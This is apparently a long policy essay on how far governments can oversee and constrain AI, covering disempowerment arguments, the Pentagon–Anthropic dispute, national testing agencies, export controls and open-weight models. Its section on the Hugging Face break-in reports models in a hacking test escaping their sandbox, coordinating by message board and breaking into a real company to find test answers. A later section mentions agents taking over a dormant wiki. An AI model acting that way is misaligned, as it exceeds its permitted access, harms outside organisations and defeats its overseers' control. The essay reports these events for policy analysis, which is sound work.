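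5. Elections might continue, but ignoring the result, or making it irrelevant, would cost a government less.
6. The economy and culture would be changing in the same way, so people couldn't rely on wages, strikes or public opinion to restore their influence.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

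The second step has good historical support in some cases. The paper cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who linked more inclusive government in Europe to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. But being needed doesn't guarantee freedom. After the Black Death made labour scarce, serfdom declined in western Europe, while lords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants to the land. Plantation owners refused to free enslaved workers because they needed their labour. Workers gained from being needed only where they could also leave, organise or fight.

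The fifth step is less convincing when applied to an established democracy. Pensioners don't serve in the army and many pay little tax on earnings, yet politicians court them because they vote. If everyone lived on public money, they could in principle vote to continue the payments. But this works only while there are people who make the government respect the vote, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those people to become unnecessary too.

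### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future economy run on AI to countries that depend on oil. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A ruler with oil has less financial reason to build schools, because educating people doesn't increase oil production.

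The results vary enormously, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

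Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a serious rebellion and had to win people over, whereas Equatorial Guinea's president faced no comparable threat. So a state that doesn't need its people's taxes can still look after them, but often because they could otherwise overthrow it. If AI makes rebellion hopeless, such a state will have less reason to do so.

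Norway gives more grounds for optimism. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Most rich democracies would likewise enter an AI economy with their institutions already in place. Researchers also disagree about how much oil harms democracy. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and found that oil did not tend to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies.

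No oil state is a complete test, because even Saudi Arabia needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil.

### Rights without economic leverage

If citizens' influence came only from their economic value, people whom employers rejected would never have won rights. In April 1977 about 150 disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal office in San Francisco to demand long-delayed rules against disability discrimination by organisations that received federal money. Many of them had little hope of a job, so a strike would not have put pressure on anyone. They stayed for nearly four weeks, and the government signed the rules.

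They did have other kinds of leverage. Reporters covered the protest, local politicians sympathised, and the Black Panthers brought hot meals. A parallel occupation in Washington ended after about a day because officials refused to let food in. The authorities in San Francisco could have emptied the building at any time, but only by ordering guards to drag people out of wheelchairs in front of cameras.

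The protest is evidence that moral argument and publicity can win rights for a minority while everyone else keeps their jobs and votes. It doesn't show what would happen if nearly everybody lost economic leverage at once. Together with the Oman case, though, it suggests that the loss of taxable work is not the greatest danger. Both governments gave way because using force would have been damaging or shameful, and people would have had to carry it out. A state with machines to watch and police its people could refuse their demands much more easily.

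### Officials who can refuse

Civil servants can delay an abusive order, leak it or decline to carry it out. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) calls them a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist because politicians don't know exactly what they think or do. That is changing as governments collect more data about their staff and use AI to combine records once kept in separate systems. A leader could search for disloyal officials across a whole ministry instead of relying on informers. Nagawa wants stronger legal protection for officials' independence.

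Officials with such independence can also obstruct an elected government that is acting lawfully. Independence doesn't always help, either. Lawyers in the Australian and Dutch governments objected in writing, but their superiors carried on. Refusal works best when an outsider, such as a judge or a journalist, learns of it.

Soldiers' refusal to fire on civilians can be decisive. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), an introduction to a collection from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives Bangladesh as an example of young protesters using phones and social media to drive out a leader. But the army's role was at least as important. In August 2024 its commanders decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister fled the next day. A government that could enforce a curfew with autonomous weapons would not depend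 on soldiers' willingness to fire.

Feldstein and Joshi report that digital repression is rising. The average country's score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025 on an index that covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. Scores also rose in democracies that had done little of this before, including the United States, Italy and Argentina. They think AI is a big factor, because it lets security services search messages, bank records and camera footage quickly, and falling prices mean poorer governments can afford it. However, the index can't separate AI's effect from other causes. Governments can shut down the internet without AI, and some leaders would have become more repressive anyway.

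### The autocrat's error rate

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI can give rulers the control they hope for. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging people. If it is too low, the police harass many harmless people and provoke resentment, but if it is too high, they miss real opponents.

The problem is severe because real opponents are rare. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are organising a protest. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 people, of whom 90 are organisers. If the police raise the threshold so that the system wrongly flags only one person in 10,000, the number of false matches falls to about 100, but the system might then catch only 30 of the organisers.

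Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening before sensitive dates and loosening after a backlash. Their example is China's sudden retreat from its "zero covid" restrictions in December 2022, weeks after protesters held up blank sheets of paper. The example fits the pattern but is weak evidence about AI, because local officials imposed much of the policy and the economy was also suffering.

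The error rate matters less if false alarms create little trouble for the state. Arresting 10,000 people would cause an uproar, but AI agents could read 10,000 people's messages without anyone noticing and pass the 200 most suspicious names to the police. Better models also reduce both kinds of error. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that the trade-off never disappears, but a ruler doesn't need a perfect system, because people who think the state may be watching often keep quiet even if they aren't on any list.

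### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that supplies AI to the state can also refuse its demands, as Anthropic did in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

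The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" the department, and gave it until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off from the department's other contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth carried out his first threat.

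The day before the deadline, the company's chief executive gave its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions and supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He did not permanently rule out weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, but he said that current models were too unreliable for this and that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops.

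The department argued that it couldn't depend on a supplier that might interfere. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a senior official, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also said he doubted that the software would keep working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The AFPI, a think tank that supports the administration's policies, made the democratic argument most directly. It said that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

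Anthropic sued under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August the California court ruled mostly for the company. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a proper hearing first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models, and the court found that Anthropic had no back door into deployed systems. The judge stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked but could not ban its contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

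In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader 2018 law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Since the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, it could limit what the department was able to do. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at saboteurs, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and becoming a national security threat.

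Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned similar rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

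Both sides have a point about democracy. Nobody elected Amodei, and it is a problem when a country's army needs a company's permission. But "any lawful use" is a weak safeguard when the law predates the technology, and if a government can cripple a firm for refusing, fewer firms will refuse. The California court's distinction is sensible. A state should be free to stop buying from a company that won't accept its terms, but the company should be able to refuse without losing the rest of its business.

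Even if Anthropic wins, its refusal protects people only from surveillance that uses Claude. Hegseth said he had other suppliers, and a state with capable models of its own wouldn't need to ask any of them. A company can also easily change its terms of service, just as AI companies have weakened their promises to pause development. Only Congress can decide whether the government may buy Americans' data and have AI search it, and that decision would bind the department and every supplier.

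## How much capacity do governments have over AI today?

A government can have a lot of legal power over AI but very little money or staff. The Pentagon could threaten to cut Anthropic off from every other defence contractor and carry out the threat within days. Yet the American office that tests AI models for danger has $10 million a year and no permanent director.

| | Main body | Staff and money | Power over developers | Recent use |
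|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Voluntary testing, but also export-control orders | Two Anthropic models off the market, 12 June to 1 July 2026 |
| **United Kingdom** | AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year (November 2026), over 150 staff (early 2025) | None to compel | Cyber tests of OpenAI models, published 1 December 2026 |
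| **European Union** | AI Office | Over 140 staff, more than 40 in its safety unit (2026) | Information, model access, fines and recalls, since 2 August 2026 | First formal requests for information, 24 August 2026 |
| **China** | Cyberspace Administration | No published count for AI | Review before a public launch, since August 2023 | 302 services on file by the end of 2024 |

### An American testing centre without a director

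The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities and security flaws, but can't require companies to provide them. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

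According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The public has lost evaluations like the one the centre published in September 2025 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on one of those models were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. A result like that could help any business choosing a model. ABC News draws a contrast with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and base national standards on it.

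In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, former officials described an informal arrangement in which the centre's staff reported to a White House office. Being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. But the White House also wants American companies to lead the world in AI, so it has a motive to soften a bad test result. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders couldn't tell if that had happened.

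Congress may give the federal AI security centre more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. This would allow Congress to provide the money later but wouldn't require it to. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that $20 million was not enough and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

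### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice, although the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

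The Commerce Department abruptly took a leading AI product off the market, which few governments could do. It needed neither a new law nor a large agency, so the budget of a state's testing centre is a poor measure of its power over AI.

The procedures for using this power were much weaker than the power itself. When a government licenses a drug, the maker knows roughly what it has to prove, who will judge the evidence, how long they will take and where it can appeal. Congress wrote export-control law for a different purpose, to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the public consultation and most of the court review that apply to other agencies' decisions. A company can still argue that the government has violated its constitutional rights, but it has no published safety standard to cite.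 In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. A developer preparing a new model therefore has to guess which abilities would trigger an order and which safeguards would get it lifted.

Officials have reasons to work this way. They may need to act within hours against a danger that no rule anticipated, and a detailed public explanation could help attackers. These are good reasons for an emergency order lasting a few weeks, but much weaker ones for a permanent system run the same way, because officials with so much discretion can favour a friendly company or punish a difficult one. In August, a federal court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

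### British expertise

ABC News puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth that of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which implies that the British institute gets around $80 million a year. Voss, a member of the European Parliament who wanted a larger European office, estimated that the British institute had more than 150 staff in early 2025.

Its cyber tests are an example of what this money buys. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Both models broke in unaided on every run they completed and did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no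 model had beaten even the institute's much smaller, weakly defended network until April.

The institute also reported that the task was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Banks and hospitals need these details to judge how worried to be, and so do ministers, who would otherwise have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its models could do. OpenAI had given both models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", and the institute judged that its own results supported the rating.

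The institute cannot demand a model, delay a release or order a company to fix anything. Companies cooperate because they get expert testing and some credibility, but a company that expects an embarrassing result has less reason to. Ministers can still warn likely targets, and other governments can act on what the institute finds. Counting legal authority among the resources that Lindvall and Teorell multiply together would therefore understate Britain's capacity, giving it a score close to zero despite its expertise.

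### What Brussels can demand

Until August 2026 the European Union also relied on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model in May, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without yet discussing access. Also in May, the director of the Commission's AI Office reminded lawmakers that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August, IAPP reports.

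The EU's AI Act had set duties for developers of general-purpose models a year earlier, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until that date. It can now request information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with the $1 million that California can charge for a violation.

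Companies also know what procedure the Commission will follow. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation that has been in force since 10 August. It covers how the Commission appoints outside experts, how a company must provide access to its model, and how the company can see the case file and answer preliminary findings before any fine. The American order in June had no comparable rulebook, but the European procedure will probably take much longer than 19 days.

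The EU's AI Office used its powers for the first time on 24 August, when it requested information from AI developers. More than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were not simple, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models that pose systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) had to answer additional questions.

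The AI Office needs staff to read the companies' answers. The Commission told a member of parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit and most of those with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit in late July. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The safety unit thus has little more than one person for each company that received a request. Only a handful of those companies build frontier models, though, so the unit can concentrate on them.

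Recruiting is the harder problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the office did not announce an appointment until the summer of 2026, when it named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

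The AI Office supervises the models and the products that their own developers build on them. National authorities supervise most other AI products, and many governments have been slow to set these authorities up. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a product already covered by safety law, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

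The postponement gives national authorities time to prepare, but some of their work has already begun. They share responsibility for enforcing the Act's bans, which include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A worker whose employer installs such a system has a legal right, but in practice needs a staffed national office to take the complaint.

### What China checks before release

China has required the most from companies before they release AI services. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, the company must assess its security and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator's provincial office reviews the filing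 first, then passes it to the national office. This is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because the company can't launch the service until the regulator accepts it.

A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, set out how to do the assessment. A company, or a contractor it hired, had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a random sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The company also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples of each, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stopped developers from passing with a chatbot that refused everything. A national standard with similar requirements replaced this one in November 2025.

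Chinese officials test AI models themselves as well as using the company's own results. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to models from large companies and start-ups. Many of the questions were about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services.

China has reviewed more AI products before release than any other government in the table. Companies can also read the Chinese standard and count their own failures, which they couldn't do under the American order. But the standard's first group of risks concerns content that violates "core socialist values". A chatbot can give acceptable answers about the Communist Party and still be able to break into a computer network. China has built considerable capacity for an aim that its citizens had no chance to vote on, and much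 of that capacity wouldn't help with loss of control over AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated system with no direct route to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetched software packages, used it to get online, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test.

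OpenAI had earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one of the company's teams saw agents using a message board to communicate with one another and getting online without permission. But the people who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or what it meant. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's own staff and software detected and stopped the attack, and the company announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. The next day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it told the public on 21 July.

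No government seems to have discovered for itself that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into three organisations during tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them before going public, Foo (2026) reported. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, according to 高. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its models were responsible. It can't have given the Commission more than about a day's notice of this, and Benifei may not have heard. In the United States, OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives no dates.

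California was the obvious place to require reporting by law, since OpenAI is based there. The state's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within a day if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt (McGuireWoods, 2025). A California State Senate press release lists major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model as examples.

The legal definition is narrower than the press release. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that it has four categories, which laws in New York and Illinois copy, and that three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls, but only if three things are true:

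1. The model used deceptive techniques against the developer.
2. This happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. It demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI could dispute each of these. The agents may have been using every available route to solve a problem, without trying to hide anything. The test was designed to provoke hacking, though not an attack on a real company. And a break-in that injured no one and did little financial damage is far less serious than a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably didn't require a report. They object that officials would often need the information in a report to tell whether the conditions for requiring one were met. Even a mandatory report has to contain little more than the date and a short summary.

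The federal government had no AI law it could use. Prosecutors could have looked at the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it mainly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and OpenAI had not intended the attack. Export controls would also have been a poor fit, because they restrict who may receive a technology, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. British officials could only ask questions, though they had some useful knowledge because Britain's institute had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. OpenAI cited those test results in its first public account.

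OpenAI already had duties under the EU's AI Act on 21 July, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover the next one. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, so an accident involving only unreleased prototypes might fall outside it altogether. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

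The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their incidents after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is the clearest example so far of what legal power adds, since the British institute would have had to rely on whatever the companies gave it.

Governments can require incident reports but may still not get them promptly. OpenAI filed an EU incident report on a different case, in which its agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. This incident happened in the spring, and the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report.

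China's release rules would have done no better if a Chinese company had caused such an accident, because they exempt models that aren't offered to the public. Separate rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, might have helped, because they give most network operators four hours to report a sufficiently serious attack. The government would probably have heard from the victim well before the developer understood what its models had done.

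In all four places, officials depended on a company to notice that something had gone wrong. OpenAI had access to every log, yet it took about eight weeks from the first signs to understand what was happening. A regulator with the right to inspect those logs might have asked about the message board in June, but only if it employed someone who could recognise it.

### Budgets of older regulators

CAISSI has about $10 million for the whole AI industry, far less than regulators in other dangerous industries have. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested $7.2 billion for fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration had about $1.7 billion for its safety work alone, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had $944 million, or about $10 million for each of the 94 commercial reactors in the United States.

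These comparisons exaggerate the gap. The FDA also regulates food, cosmetics, tobacco and medical devices, and it inspects factories around the world. The nuclear regulator supervises radioactive materials in hospitals as well as reactors. Only a few companies build frontier models, and CAISSI licenses none of them. Other parts of the American government also test AI. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, for example, has examined Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. CAISSI's $10 million does not include any of that work.

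The sources of funding also differ. Nuclear operators pay most of their regulator's budget through fees, and drug and device makers pay a large share of the FDA's. In fiscal 2025 the FDA charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application that included clinical data, so the fees from three such applications would have covered CAISI's costs for a year. Drug companies also pay for the clinical trials, and the FDA's reviewers check the results. An AI regulator that could make developers run and pay for agreed tests would need a smaller budget than one that had to run every test itself.

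A larger budget would also achieve less in AI than in medicine, at least for now. FDA reviewers judge trials by methods that statisticians have refined for decades, while people who test AI models are still working out what to measure. Until there is a standard to apply, hiring a thousand reviewers would mostly produce paperwork. The British institute's cyber tests suggest that a fairly small group can learn a great deal if its members are skilled enough.

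Skilled people are expensive, however. At the seven-figure pay that Transformer describes, CAISI could hire at most ten of them, even if it spent its entire budget on staff and nothing on computers.

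## Can one country steer a technology that crosses borders?

A government's laws mostly bind people and property within its borders, but an AI model is a file that anyone with a fast connection can copy in a few hours. With ten times its budget, the American testing centre could hire some of the best testers in the world, but they would still have no right to enter a laboratory in Beijing.

### What a state can reach

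A state can most easily control things that stay in one place. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, so officials know where it is. Chips are small enough to smuggle, but only a few factories can make the best ones. A state can also give orders to companies on its territory and decide what anyone may sell to its residents.

Other parts of the technology cross borders easily. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A company can rent computing power abroad without moving any chips. It can also relocate, as the start-up Manus did when it left China for Singapore in 2025.

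Some countries can steer AI across borders better than others. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, and in June it took two of Anthropic's models off the market simply by issuing an order. The EU hosts few developers, but it can set conditions for selling to its roughly 450 million fairly rich consumers. Moldova has neither advantage. Its government can choose what its own offices buy, but no developer will redesign a model to keep Moldova as a customer.

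Even changing suppliers can be difficult. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) points out that a public service leaving its cloud provider may have to rewrite its software, move huge amounts of data and retrain its staff. A country can own a data centre and still depend on foreign chips and updates. Tran therefore thinks a country's ability to correct a mistake or switch to something else matters more than what it owns.

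A small country can be powerful if it controls something everyone needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has refused to let it sell these machines to China, though it did so under heavy American pressure.

### Chips and rented computers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, including many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But a data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia's chips and let a Chinese company train models on them over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on chip shipments.

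Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by using a subsidiary in Singapore, because the location of the parent company's headquarters counts. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned.

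"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would take nearly eight months to train the Swiss model Apertus and over ten years to train a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips for a good deal of useful work, but not enough to train a frontier model in one place.

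The rule seems likely to slow some Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. But enforcing the rule requires finding out who really owns each customer, often in a country where American inspectors have little authority. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, PBS News reported.

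The same rule removed the export classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Chip controls affect who can build powerful AI, but not what those who still have chips build it for.

### Selling to Europeans

A large market has power over foreign companies only as long as they want to stay. If a developer makes €2 billion a year in Europe and European rules cost it €300 million, it will comply. A country where it makes €20 million could not get it to accept the same rules, because the developer would lose less by leaving.

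Whether the rules spread beyond Europe depends on how much it costs a company to treat Europeans differently. If a separate European version costs €100 million a year, and following the rules everywhere costs an extra €50 million, the company will follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread the Brussels effect. It should work well for safety testing, since a company that has tested a model for Europe doesn't need to test it again for Brazil. It works less well for features that a company can switch off or withhold. In 2024 Meta held back some of its Llama models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation.

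The EU can now fine developers and have models withdrawn, but only from its own market. Withdrawing a model in Europe won't stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack European hospitals.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not serving foreign users through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance.

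The exemption matters because Chinese companies publish the best downloadable models. A Chinese rule requiring these companies to keep their weights private might do more to slow the spread of powerful AI than any American rule on chips.

### How long could a national restriction last?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market, and that the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. So if the United States restricted an ability that had just appeared in its companies' products, people might be able to download a model with a similar ability about three months later.

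The delay varies by ability. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months for cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which later took over the British institute's hardest test network, appeared in September. If that delay holds, a downloadable model with similar skills would arrive around March or April 2027.

The estimate leaves out several things that could make a restriction last longer. Companies have stronger models they haven't released, so a government that acted before release would gain time. Developers of open models also train them on the answers of closed ones, a method known as distillation, which they couldn't do with a restricted model that nobody outside the company could use. The largest open models need expensive hardware, though a criminal gang could rent it.

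However, the estimate compares models' abilities but not their safeguards, which people can remove from a downloaded model. It also averages many tests, so a dangerous ability could spread sooner than estimated.

In three months, a bank could repair many of the flaws a new model can find. That delay would be much less useful against a model that helps people design pathogens, because no one can vaccinate the world in that time. Governments would have to act together to restrict such an ability for longer, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

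### From a spray-can ban to a world treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

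ClO + O → Cl + O₂

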